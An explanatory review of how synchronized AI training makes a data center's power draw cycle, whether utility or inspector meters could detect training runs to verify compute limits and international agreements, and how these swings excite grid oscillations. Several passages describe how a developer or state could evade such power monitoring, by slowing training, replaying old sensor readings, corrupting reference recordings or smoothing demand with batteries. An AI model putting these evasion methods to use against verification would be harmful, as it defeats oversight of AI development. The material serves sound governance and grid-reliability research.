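# What electricity load data can reveal about large AI training runs

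## How synchronized training draws power and how a grid responds

Training a large AI model means running thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, on a single job for weeks or months. In each round of training, the chips all compute and then pause to exchange results, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls. Utilities and grid operators keep records of the power that flows to large customers, and those records may contain traces of a training run. Could a utility, a grid operator or an outside inspector use them to tell whether a run took place, when it ran and how large it was? Answering that requires understanding how a grid stays in balance and what the chips do during a training step.

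### Power, balance and frequency

A watt measures the rate of energy use. The NVIDIA H100, the chip behind most of the published measurements, is rated for up to 700 watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) puts California's total demand on a typical day at 30 to 40 GW. Data centers from before the AI boom mostly drew under 100 MW. The paper gives a range of 300 MW to 10 GW for the new training campuses, though the top of that range is still a projection and the largest sites partly in operation are around 2 GW.

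Power lines store almost no energy, so generators must match customers' demand at every moment. In North America, the voltage on the lines alternates 60 times a second (60 hertz, or Hz), and this frequency follows the speed of the large spinning generators. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow a little and the frequency falls. If demand suddenly drops, the generators speed up and the frequency rises. Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through equipment, also shifts, mostly near the place where the load changed. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Stanford design for smoothing the power of a server rack, gives the narrow margins as 59.9 to 60.1 Hz, and 114 to 126 volts for a US household supply. It also notes that a fast gas turbine can change its output by only 10 to 20 MW per minute. That has been enough because total demand normally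 changes slowly.

Data centers have battery units (uninterruptible power supplies, or UPS) that carry the servers for seconds if the grid supply falters, and backup generators that take over if the trouble lasts. A switch from the grid to this backup is called a load transfer, and at the grid connection it looks as if the demand has disappeared. Jensen and colleagues point out that engineers did not design conventional UPS systems to smooth swings that last seconds, so the rise and fall of power during training mostly passes through to the grid.

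### One training step

Nearly all large runs use synchronous training, in which all chips finish each step before any starts the next. In each step, every chip takes a different small share of the training data. It computes the model's predictions in the forward pass, then works out in the backward pass how each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, should change to reduce the error. These proposed changes are called gradients, and they differ between chips because the data does. An operation called all-reduce sums or averages the gradients across the cluster and gives each chip the same result. The chips then update their parameters and begin the next step.

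During synchronized training, a GPU can draw close to its rated maximum power while it computes, then fall close to idle while it exchanges gradients, according to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025). The paper is a joint work from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a cycle in which each step lasts as long as the slowest GPU needs, because no chip can run ahead. Many GPUs go briefly idle while they wait for the last one, so a single chip's power trace looks like a square wave, according to Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows the same shape in measurements from eight servers training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with regular drops on all eight at once.

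Power also varies within the high part of the wave. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) sampled individual GPUs every tenth of a second. They found a short burst of high power in the forward pass, then a longer and more uneven stretch in the backward pass, which needs two matrix multiplications for a typical layer where the forward pass needs one. Their runs fine-tuned models that were already trained, and the main collection used four GPUs at a time. A frontier run follows the same order of operations in a step, but the depth and timing of its power dips may differ.

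Real power dips are often shallower than those of a square wave, because training software overlaps some of the data exchange with computation. Choukse and colleagues say that most jobs still have a significant synchronization step at the end of each iteration. Asynchronous methods would remove the wait, but they worsen accuracy and convergence.

The iteration cadence is the rate at which training steps repeat. Choukse and colleagues report power swings that recur at intervals ranging from a second or less to tens of seconds, depending on the scale of the job. The cadence barely varies within a run. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* models the duration of step i as 1 / (f₀(1 + ξᵢ)), where f₀ is a frequency fixed for the whole run and ξᵢ is a small random error.

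### Why the chips add up

Grid planners have long relied on load diversity, in which millions of customers switch things on and off at different times and the total load stays smooth. Bashir and colleagues distinguish correlation from synchronization. A heat wave makes every air conditioner in a city work harder, so the loads are correlated, but the compressors still start and stop at different seconds. Ordinary data centers behave similarly. *Balance of power*, which Gan and Ranganathan (2025) wrote for Google, contrasts the tens of thousands of unrelated workloads in a traditional server cluster with training, where the whole batch runs in step.

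Suppose each of N loads fluctuates around its average with a standard deviation of σ watts. If the loads are independent, their variances add, so the total has a variance of Nσ² and a standard deviation of σ√N. If they move in step, their deviations add, so the total has a standard deviation of σN. Average demand grows in proportion to N in both cases. As a fraction of average demand, the fluctuations therefore shrink as more independent loads are added but stay the same for synchronized loads.

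If a chip spends half its time at a low power level and half at 600 W above it, the standard deviation of its power draw (σ) is 300 W. For 100,000 such chips, the standard deviation of the total is about 95 kW if they run independently and 30 MW if they run in step.

In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) measured how power varied as they added servers at the US National Laboratory of the Rockies. They fine-tuned a language model on 2 to 16 servers and trained an image generator on 1 to 16, with four H100s in each server. In both cases the standard deviation of power grew linearly with the number of servers, as expected if their power rises and falls together. If the servers varied independently, it would grow with the square root of their number. These tests used at most 64 GPUs, far fewer than a hundred thousand, but Choukse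 and colleagues, who had production data from far larger jobs, also say that the swings grow in proportion to the number of GPUs.

The synchrony comes from the job, though, so separate training jobs on one campus need not step together, and when they don't, their power swings partly cancel in the same square-root fashion. Le Roux Tardif (2026), in *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?*, examines whether a shared power cap that slows every job when total demand is high could cause them to synchronize. In this analysis, a fast cap pushes the jobs' main cycles apart, while a cap whose response lags by more than half a cycle can pull them together. These results come from theory and simulation, with no facility data, so independent jobs look like the safer default assumption for now.

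### A worked example

How big is the swing from one very large job? Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*, work it out for 100,000 H100s. They take 700 W per chip in the computing phase, about 100 W at idle, and a power chain that delivers 90% of what it draws:

100,000 × (700 W − 100 W) ÷ 0.9 = 66.7 MW

So each chip's power changes by 600 W at the chip and by 667 W at the grid connection. The formula divides by the efficiency because the site also has to draw the losses. This agrees with the paper's other figures, which are a peak of 77.8 MW in the computing phase and a floor of 11.1 MW in the waiting phase, a power swing of 66.7 MW.

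The inputs are round but reasonable numbers. Vercellino and colleagues measured 72.5 W for an idle H100 and 696 W under a stress test, which would raise the calculated swing slightly, to 69.3 MW. Real jobs lower it, probably by more, because chips that are exchanging data stay above true idle and power smoothing (software, chip features or energy storage that evens out the draw) shrinks the change further. Chaudhary and colleagues treat their square wave as an upper bound for these reasons. The formula counts only GPUs, so the 77.8 MW figure leaves out the site's processors, network equipment and cooling.

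There is a further wrinkle, which matters for anyone who wants to work backward from a grid record to a cluster. A square wave is a sum of sine waves, one at the iteration cadence and others at multiples of it. Each appears in a frequency spectrum as a spectral line, a narrow peak that marks something repeating at a steady rate. The height of the main line depends on the size of the swing and also on d, the share of each step that the chips spend computing:

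amplitude = (2 × swing ÷ π) × sin(πd)

Chaudhary and colleagues take d = 0.8 as typical of dense models, which use all their parameters on every input. At that value, the 66.7 MW swing gives a sine wave that moves 24.9 MW above and below the average. At d = 0.5, it would move about 42 MW each way. The same number of chips with the same swing can therefore produce a spectral line 1.7 times as strong because the job spends more of its time communicating.

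A change of 66.7 MW is small, about 0.2% of California's typical demand, but the cluster could make it unusually fast, every few seconds. One of the gas turbines that Jensen and colleagues describe would need between three and seven minutes to change its output by that much. Power supplies smooth only the fastest changes. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review of the modeling literature, puts the fastest change for a whole facility at roughly 50 milliseconds, although a single GPU can change its power within microseconds.

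### Pauses, starts and stops

A run's power draw has other patterns besides the step cycle. The job periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state, so that a crash does not destroy days of work. Wang and colleagues found that computation largely stops during the save and power drops to a low plateau, which recurs at regular intervals if the saves are regular. Power also changes when the partly trained model is tested. In the image-generator runs of Vercellino and colleagues, 16 servers drew between about 12 and 48 kilowatts, with the widest range during these tests. Jensen and colleagues estimated that the deepest dips in a production trace published by Choukse and colleagues come about 22 seconds apart.

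Power draw also changes at the start and end of a run. The language-model runs at the national laboratory took about three minutes to ramp up while the servers loaded the model and data. Wang and colleagues saw two flat stretches in power draw at start-up before the cycling began. At the end of a run, or after a crash, the load can drop suddenly. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* treats the start, the steady phase and the end as separate engineering problems, each with its own remedy.

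Meta made the early public statement about all this in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical paper on its Llama 3 models. Tens of thousands of GPUs, it says, may raise or lower their power at the same moment, because they are all waiting for a checkpoint or an exchange of data to finish, or because the whole job is starting or shutting down. The result can be instant fluctuations on the order of tens of megawatts across the data center, "stretching the limits of the power grid". The remark takes up one paragraph and comes with no power trace. It is also a little generous for the run in question. Llama 3 trained on up to about 16,000 H100s, and the arithmetic above gives those roughly 11 MW. (Jensen and colleagues credit Llama 3 with 50,000 GPUs, which does not match Meta's own count.)

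In the same part of the Llama paper, Meta reports 466 interruptions to the job over 54 days, an average of more than eight a day. Of these, 419 were unplanned. Since a single failed GPU can force the entire job to restart, many of the interruptions would have been visible in a load record as a drop and a recovery.

Companies have since disclosed more. Google published its account in February 2025, and Choukse and colleagues followed that August with readings from a large job on H100 racks and a spectrum with most of its energy between 0.2 and 3 Hz. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid reliability standards that US federal regulators approve, now describes larger swings. According to E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*, a big data center's demand may drop by 300 MW within moments as one training phase ends,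 then rise again just as fast.

The physics of the cycle is well established, but the exact shape of a frontier run's load at the grid connection is mostly private knowledge. Vercellino and colleagues criticize the trace from the Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA paper for covering only a few minutes and having no absolute scale. Their own measurements are public, and Wang and colleagues describe 1,788 fine-tuning runs, but both sets of measurements come from small groups of servers. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* finds that almost all simulation studies of these grid effects use synthetic load profiles or profiles derived from telemetry.

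### Serving a finished model

Much of an AI data center's work is inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. The chip first processes the whole prompt at once, at high power, and then produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, at lower power. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak*, stress that the mix of short and long requests drives this load, with no phase that the whole fleet of servers shares. The fleet's total power draw is therefore smooth, even though a single server's is jumpy.

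Li and colleagues simulated 10,000 independent inference servers, each with one GPU, using measured power traces with random starting points. At heavy load, the steepest ramps a utility would need to cover were 2 to 4 MW per minute, measured over tenths of a second. Ten thousand H100s training in step would change their power draw by 6.7 MW within a tenth of a second, a rate of about 4,000 MW per minute. The simulation somewhat understates inference ramps, because the power sensor refreshed only about twice a second, which blurs fast changes, and because the servers were assumed to be independent. The thousandfold gap is large enough to allow for both limitations.

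Over hours, the power used for inference rises and falls with user activity. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a 1 MW serving site with request patterns from Microsoft's Azure cloud, and demand rose after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m. and was lower at weekends. Training doesn't depend on user requests, so there is no reason to expect its power use to follow this pattern.

Training and serving are harder to tell apart on a single machine. Wang and colleagues found that when a fixed number of requests start together, they tend to finish together, and the next group then starts together, so power rises and falls at a steady period much as it does in training. Power does not fall to idle between these cycles under continuous serving, but it does when requests are sparse or bursty. In their tests, this widened the range of power from about 20 W to 1,100 W and made the steepest ramps about twenty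 times steeper. A strong, regular cycle on one server is therefore weak evidence of training, though it would be much harder to attribute the same cycle on ten thousand servers at once to users' requests.

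## Three views of what a load record can reveal

Some AI policy researchers want to use the power pattern of AI training to check what developers are doing. Others think the pattern could support a suspicion but never settle it. Grid operators and data center engineers mostly want to eliminate the pattern. These groups overlap, and several people who propose power meters as a check have also written the most careful accounts of where meters fail.

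### A meter outside the developer's control

Some governments have based legal duties on the amount of computation that goes into a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the US and the UK have relied on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them. Under a treaty between rival countries, neither side would have much reason to believe the other's figures.

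*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to check compliance with such agreements. Energy monitoring is one of five that need little or no cooperation from the suspected country. A government could obtain grid data by espionage or measure activity on the grid with its own devices. It would then estimate the FLOP performed at a site from the energy that reaches it, and compare the estimate with what the agreement allows. Economists have similarly used China's energy use to question its official growth figures. This method does not use the rise and fall of power within each training step. Wasil and colleagues concede that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations, and that a country could mask a data center's demand by putting the data center inside a power plant.

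Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how inspectors could tell that the chips at a known site are not taking part in a large training run. Reading the code would help a great deal, but a government might guard it as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Scher and Thiergart therefore consider sensors outside the chips that measure power draw, network traffic and similar quantities. One sign they list is many GPUs changing their power draw at the same moment, and they cite Meta's remark about Llama 3 as an example.

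They doubt that such signs would remain reliable against a determined state. It could add servers to a job gradually, or slow its training until the chips look as lightly loaded as they do during inference. In their illustration, training uses 40% of a chip's capacity and inference uses 20%, so disguising the training would take twice the time or twice as many chips, which a government might accept.

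Scher and Thiergart's remedy is to record the power signature of an approved job. Inspectors get temporary access to the code, confirm that the chips are running the approved job, such as inference on a particular model, and record the power draw. They then monitor only the power, and ask to see the code again if the readings differ from the recording. This makes cheating harder because the power draw of hidden training has to resemble that of one specific job. However, inspectors need access to the code again whenever the approved work changes substantially. Scher and Thiergart judge the method feasible within two years, though they also see promise in limiting the network links between small groups of chips so that the groups cannot exchange gradients fast enough for a large run.

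*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the signature method on a single GPU and found that its weak point was the reference recording. If inspectors leave out an approved job, the monitor usually raises false alarms, which make the mistake obvious. If the developer secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may classify training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors can test the monitor by openly running training, but Kimpson found that a monitor based on a slightly corrupted recording can pass this test and still miss training hidden alongside inference.

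*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting sensors outside AI chips, even though the chips already measure their own power, because a chip that reports on itself is checking its own work. Chip designers often trade security for speed, and they usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, so one bad design could mean replacing millions of chips. A separate sensor can be simple, and technicians can add it to existing data centers. Both countries would examine its design, and the host country would restrict what it can transmit, to make sure it is not a spying device. Inspectors would add up the declared jobs and use the sensors to check that these account for nearly all the computing the chips did. The paper says this approach still has unsolved technical problems.

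Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) explain in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the developer's own software reads the built-in sensors, so the developer could invent the readings or replay old ones from an approved job while a hidden job runs. An auditor can prevent this by clamping their own current probe around the GPU's supply cables. To fool the probe, the developer would have to change how the chip runs the job.

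Kimpson, Baker and Graham made this case most fully in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026). They put the meter at the input of a rack or a whole facility, so its data is closer to an ordinary load record than data from the other sensors. In their setup, the developer knows how the detector works and controls everything behind the meter, including the job schedule and any batteries. The inspector owns the meter and chooses how often to take readings.

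Synchronous training puts a narrow spectral line in those readings, and a developer who wants to blur it has to make the training steps less regular. Random pauses leave expensive chips idle. Varying the amount of work in each step avoids the pauses, but then some steps average their gradients over very large batches, and beyond a certain batch size the extra data adds little to what the model learns from that step. The three accept that a developer can hide training, but argue that doing so is expensive. In their simulations, the detector found nearly every undisguised run, and the most effective disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to train a small test model. Scher and Thiergart thought a state might accept roughly that much extra compute, so the argument is more convincing for a company than for a government.

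A utility's own meter at the grid connection is outside the developer's control and can be read without access to the building. A probe on a GPU's supply cable requires inspectors inside, probably all the time, as Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge. Because the two measure power at such different places, success with a cable probe is weak evidence about what a utility could learn from its records.

### A supporting clue at best

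The simplest objection is that a meter records a rhythm, which things other than training can also produce. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* acknowledges this and gives examples, including ordinary software that repeats at a steady rate, requests that arrive at regular intervals, and the power controller inside a GPU. A job could even carry out every part of a training step and then discard the update, which would produce the same power record but no trained model. If a site has permission for small training runs, the spectral line does not show which run produced it or how large that run is.

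Ansari adds that power monitoring alone cannot tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or molecular dynamics. Ansari rates it as ready for coarse detection now, and as able to identify AI in the near term if inspectors combine it with other signals. In April 2026 Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. Researchers have since begun to report rates, but only for simulated facilities and single GPUs. The missing figures matter because a false alarm under a treaty could mean wrongly accusing a country. Confusing training with scientific computing is less of a worry at the largest sites, because hardly any publicly known climate simulation uses a hundred thousand GPUs.

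A second objection concerns the conversion from energy to FLOP that Wasil and colleagues propose. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that the energy an arithmetic operation uses varies with the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage. The developer can choose all of these, and a power meter registers none of them separately. A small number of energy-intensive operations can therefore draw the same power as a large number of low-energy ones. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that power measurements alone place only a weak limit on hidden computing, and they recommend combining them with other evidence, such as re-running the declared work on trusted chips.

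In the same month, the same three people argued in one paper that a power meter can expose training and in another that it reveals little about computing. The first paper is about using the rhythm of the load to tell whether a certain kind of job is running, while the second is about using only total energy to work out how many operations took place. Both can be right, in which case a load record could show that a run took place but leave its size uncertain.

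Training and inference may also become harder to tell apart. Bulk inference, such as scoring a model on a large set of test questions, has no scattered user requests to smooth its power draw, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* warns that the draw may cycle much as it does in training. The same may be true of a group of servers that only processes prompts.

The activity that monitors need to detect may also change. Scher and Thiergart expect substantial danger to come from inference and from post-training, the further training of a model after its main run. They also expect dangerous training runs to need less compute as methods improve. Smaller runs are harder to find. Ansari cites the language model BLOOM, whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, or 0.05% of the power of a 300 MW campus.

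Finally, future training runs may need less synchronization. Scher and Thiergart list advances in distributed training, which spreads one run over many sites, among the main difficulties of verifying a treaty. They imagine a large run split across sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, and they expect a country that breaks a ban to train this way. The detector in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* is not meant for runs that have no synchronous steps.

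This last worry is about the future, and it is easy to overstate. Choukse and colleagues report that asynchronous methods lose accuracy, which gives developers a reason to avoid them. Spreading a run over several sites does not by itself remove the cycle, since the chips at each site may still work in step. By Chaudhary and colleagues' formula, a site with 5,000 H100s would have a power swing of about 3.3 MW. A regional grid operator could easily miss a swing of that size, but a meter at the site's own connection might detect it.

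### A hazard to engineer away

NERC, utilities and the developers' own engineers assume that the pattern reaches the grid, and they worry about its effects there rather than trying to detect anything. Choukse and colleagues, who are among those engineers, warn that a power cycle at the wrong frequency could set off growing vibrations in generator shafts or oscillations along transmission lines, much as well-timed pushes send a playground swing higher. In the worst case, this would damage equipment.

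They also state that several utilities have documented effects of synchronized computing loads. However, they cite the same reference for a 2019 oscillation that began at an unstable generating unit in Florida, so it is weak support for a claim about computers. The case for smoothing is based more on the size of the swings and the known behavior of generators than on a public record of damage.

Utilities can respond by setting limits at the grid connection. Choukse and colleagues describe limits on how fast a site may raise or lower its demand, and on how much of its fluctuation may fall within a sensitive range of frequencies, such as 0.1 to 20 Hz. The detector in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* searches from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz, so everything the inspector would look for lies within the range where the utility would limit fluctuation.

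This can happen without anyone intending to conceal anything. Choukse and colleagues want a remedy that satisfies different utilities, barely slows training and wastes little energy. They don't require that an outsider still be able to recognize the job afterwards.

A battery that charges while the chips wait and discharges while they compute could flatten the site's demand without changing the training. This is a problem for the argument that hiding is expensive, which assumes that a developer has to disturb the training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* acknowledges this problem and notes that a developer might install such a battery solely to benefit the grid. The developer would pay for the equipment, its wear and some lost energy, but the battery would not slow the run.

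The paper proposes putting a meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, since its charging has to follow the training steps. An inspector with access to the site could do that, but a utility that meters only the grid connection could not. Moving the meter helps less if the chips themselves smooth the load, for instance by running filler calculations during the waiting phase, although these use extra energy and may leave a faint cycle.

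### Where the views part

Most of the disagreement is over five questions, and a load record can help identify training only if the answers to all five are favorable.

1. Does the signal leave the site? The engineers' concern implies that it does at present, at least for the largest jobs. A data center with its own power plant might show the utility very little.

2. Can the instruments resolve it? Monthly energy totals would be enough for a rough estimate of a site's size. A cycle that repeats once a second needs at least two readings per second, and a record that averages over a minute has lost it.

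3. Is it distinctive? Researchers would need long recordings from real facilities, with reliable information about which jobs were running, including the bulk inference and scientific computing most likely to cause confusion.

4. Does it survive smoothing? A remedy that satisfies the utility may still leave a trace that a sensitive detector can find, because the utility needs the swings to be harmless and a developer in hiding needs them to be undetectable.

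5. Who may see the data? A utility may hold a useful record that no inspector has the right to read. Developers also have a reason to resist detailed measurement, since Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered a model's architecture and weights from physical signals such as these.

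## How large the power swings are and how far they travel

Published figures for the power swing of a single site range from about 10 MW to 300 MW, and the largest are based on the least data. Two come from instruments on the grid. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a data center in the territory of Dominion Energy, a Virginia utility. *Reliability Impacts of Large Loads* (Shamseldein, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a case from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid. The other figures come from Choukse and colleagues and from NERC.

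| Size of swing | Speed | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 MW | 0.4 Hz | Grid measurement near a 100 MW site | Mishra and colleagues |
| About 37 MW | 23 Hz | Grid measurement | Shamseldein and colleagues |
| Tens of MW | Mostly 0.2–3 Hz | Frequencies from server racks in a real job, size from a cited document | Choukse and colleagues |
| Tens of MW to over 100 MW | Below 1 Hz to tens of Hz | NERC's 2025 range for AI training | Shamseldein and colleagues |
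| About 300 MW | "In moments" | NERC statement that names no site | E&E News |

The table has no grid measurements of a known training run. Mishra and colleagues do not say what the Dominion data center was computing. In the Texas case, the swings shrank only after the facility cut its load, so the facility was the source. But the swings came 23 times a second, which is far too fast for training steps, and a data center can disturb the grid in other ways. The Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG, 2026), an association of grid engineers, lists signals from backup power equipment as a separate cause of oscillations.

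Official statements tend to blur this distinction. In *Large Electronic Load Sub-Synchronous Oscillation (LEL-SSO) Power Variation Challenges and Discussion* (2026), ERCOT engineers Zhang and Rose begin with the rapid power changes of AI training, then say the problem has occurred in the field. Their examples are the 23 Hz case and two from Dominion. Mishra and colleagues link one of the Dominion cases, a 14.7 Hz oscillation, to unstable control equipment on a weak part of the grid. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026) fairly describes oscillation events at large loads as "clearly demonstrated and observed", but that doesn't show that training caused them.

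The rack readings from Choukse and colleagues come from a real training job, so their frequencies are good evidence. Their figure of tens of megawatts for a whole site is weaker, because they support it with a server manufacturer's case study of xAI's Colossus cluster. The 300 MW figure apparently comes from a NERC white paper, *Assessment of Gaps in Existing Practices, Requirements, and Reliability Standards* (2026), but E&E News's account of it gives no site, date or recording. At 667 W per chip, a drop that large would require about 450,000 H100s to go from full power to idle at once, or fewer newer chips that draw more power. A gigawatt campus running one job could produce such a drop, but most data centers could not.

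### How a small push becomes a large swing

A forced oscillation is a repeating disturbance driven by an outside source, and it can occur even when the grid is stable. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026) note in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* that arc furnaces, smelters and particle accelerators caused such oscillations decades ago.

The generators on a grid behave a little like heavy weights joined by springs. If one generator gets slightly ahead of the others, more power flows out of it, which slows it until it falls behind and speeds up again. Engineers call each pattern of swinging a mode, and every mode has a natural frequency. Without further disturbance, the swinging normally dies away because friction, control equipment and other losses drain its energy, a process called damping.

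A load that rises and falls pushes on nearby generators in every cycle. At most frequencies, the pushes come at the wrong moments and partly cancel each other. Near a natural frequency of the grid, each push adds to the swing left by the last one, which is called resonance. The swing grows until damping removes as much energy in each cycle as the load puts in.

Chaudhary and colleagues worked out the effect for two groups of generators joined by a line. Their equations give the size of the power swing on that line, above and below its average, as

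B × A × f₀² ÷ √((f₀² − f²)² + (2ζf₀f)²)

where A is the amplitude of the load's main sine wave, f is its frequency, f₀ is the mode's natural frequency and ζ is the damping ratio, which is zero if nothing drains the swing. B depends on how the spinning mass is divided between the two groups. When f equals f₀, the expression shrinks to B × A ÷ 2ζ. With a damping ratio of 3%, the swing is then almost 17 times what a very slow cycle of the same size would cause.

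The study applied this to a standard test grid that represents New England, with 6.1 GW of demand, a natural frequency of 0.6 Hz and a B of 0.639. The load was the cluster of 100,000 H100s from the earlier worked example, whose main sine wave moves 24.9 MW each way. With a training step of 1.67 seconds and 3% damping, the power on the line swings by 266 MW each way. The extra power comes from energy stored in the generators' rotation, which the two groups of generators pass back and forth, rather than from the data center. Grid frequency strays by 0.075 Hz, passing the study's limit of 0.05 Hz within 10 seconds, or six training steps.

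If the step takes 2.5 seconds instead, the swing on the line falls to 29 MW and the frequency deviates by only 0.01 Hz. The swing is one-ninth as large, even though the chips and the site are the same. This makes it hard to estimate a cluster's size from a distant recording, because the observer could correct for the difference only by knowing the grid's natural frequency and damping at the time.

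Chaudhary and colleagues report that a 2019 power oscillation that began in Florida at 200 MW reached New England, at the other end of the eastern grid, at 50 MW, and that it lasted 18 minutes. A power plant caused the oscillation, which had a frequency of 0.25 Hz, but a training job with four-second steps would make power demand swing at the same frequency.

### Which frequencies training can reach

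Below about 1 Hz, whole regions of the grid swing against each other across long transmission lines. The modes NERC measured on the eastern grid lie between 0.16 and 0.32 Hz, matching training steps of 3.1 to 6.3 seconds. Between roughly 1 and 2.5 Hz, neighboring power plants, or generators within one plant, swing against each other. Turbine shafts twist at higher frequencies, in a band that extends beyond 100 Hz. Choukse and colleagues put the lower end of that band at 7 Hz, and Shamseldein and colleagues put it at 5 Hz.

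Most training steps take between a second and tens of seconds, so they usually repeat at 1 Hz or below, the range in which regions of a grid swing against each other. Faster steps can reach the frequencies at which neighboring plants oscillate. Chatterjee (2026), of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, writes that training may cause oscillations at 0.1 to 1 Hz and at 5 to 59 Hz. Steps in a large run repeat too slowly to produce the higher range directly. Variation within each step could produce it, since Krajacic and colleagues mention fluctuations of 5 to 30 Hz during the computing phase. Harmonics, which are multiples of the step frequency, could also reach that range, but they generally get weaker at higher multiples.

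Even small power swings can damage a generator's turbine shaft if they are sustained. Zhang and Rose estimate the largest continuous swing a generator can take by dividing the torque variation its shaft can withstand indefinitely by the factor by which the shaft amplifies swings at the generator's terminals. In their example, the shaft can withstand variations of 10% of its rated torque and amplifies swings tenfold, so the limit is 1% of the generator's rated power, or 1 MW for a 100 MW generator. Shamseldein and colleagues give a similar threshold, with a credible risk of early failure once sustained fluctuations exceed 1 to 2% of rated power. The damage accumulates as metal fatigue, and a load that cycles once a second stresses the shaft 86,400 times a day.

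However, the 1 MW limit applies at the generator. A data center some distance away could swing by much more, because the network spreads the change over many machines. ERCOT wants to calculate how much each site may vary before any nearby generator exceeds its limit. The first data center at a location could use up the whole allowance, and later ones would have to keep their demand almost flat. Setting these limits is difficult because generator owners cannot say exactly how much variation their machines can tolerate.

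### Two sets of simulations

The best-known simulations are by Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. They used two standard models of real grids, one of the western US with 179 buses (points where lines, generators and loads meet) and 60.8 GW of demand, and one of the Northeast with 140 buses and 27.7 GW. They added seven 1 GW data centers to the western model and three to the northeastern one, so that data centers made up about a tenth of demand.

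Four-fifths of each site's demand was constant. The rest was AI work, mostly one large training job whose power fell by about 30% in each waiting phase. The main job's power therefore swung by roughly 54 MW at each site, which is modest for a gigawatt campus. Each large job ran its steps at its own rate, between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz, and step length varied randomly by about 10%.

In the western model, the frequency at the worst-affected generator moved by about 0.2 Hz from peak to trough. That is the entire normal margin between 59.9 and 60.1 Hz. Ko and Zhu then changed one condition at a time:

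- **Range of cadences.** Oscillations grew when all the large jobs ran between 0.95 and 1.05 Hz, close to one of the grid's modes. A wider range, from 0.1 to 2 Hz, made them smaller but added a slow component near 0.2 Hz.
- **Site size.** Three sites of 2.3 GW caused larger oscillations than seven of 1 GW, although total demand was the same.
- **Siting.** Ko and Zhu expected a cluster of neighboring sites to be worse, but spreading the sites out produced the larger oscillations, because some of them were now close to other modes. Clustering had its own cost, since in one run the local voltage fell so low that the simulation stopped.
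- **Spinning mass.** Halving the generators' inertia doubled the oscillation to more than 0.4 Hz. Replacing seven generators with renewable sources left even less inertia, yet the oscillation was smaller than at the start, because the change also removed the mode near 1 Hz.

In the northeastern model, frequency moved by only about 0.1 Hz because that grid had no troublesome modes above 0.5 Hz. How closely the power swings match a grid's own modes in frequency explains more of these results than any other factor.

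The absolute numbers are hard to trust because both models already contained unstable modes, whose swings grow without any outside push. The western model had them at 0.852, 1.06 and 1.44 Hz. A real grid in that condition would need repair before anyone connected a data center to it. Near 1 Hz, the grid's movement tracks the data centers' demand fairly closely, so the load is driving the movement there. Below 1 Hz the match is poor, and the model's instability accounts for much of the movement. The comparisons between cases are therefore more useful than the 0.2 Hz figure. The load profiles are also synthetic, although researchers at Amazon Web Services and Meta told Ko and Zhu that the profiles resemble real ones.

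Krajacic and colleagues avoided this weakness by starting from stable grids. Their smallest model had a 150 MW data center within a 1,500 MW load, and they varied the strength of the surrounding grid, meaning how well it holds its voltage steady when a load changes. On the weakest grid they tested, the voltage stayed within bounds when the data center's demand swung 70 MW above and below its average but collapsed at 80 MW, even though the grid's damping ratio was almost 25%, which is high. With two or three times the grid strength, the same load caused only a steady oscillation.

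The limit also depended on damping and frequency. When Krajacic and colleagues cut the generator's damping coefficient to a tenth, the weakest grid failed when the load swung by just over 41 MW each way. Shifting the load's frequency to 10% below the resonant frequency raised the limit to about 75 MW, and shifting it to 10% above raised the limit to about 136 MW.

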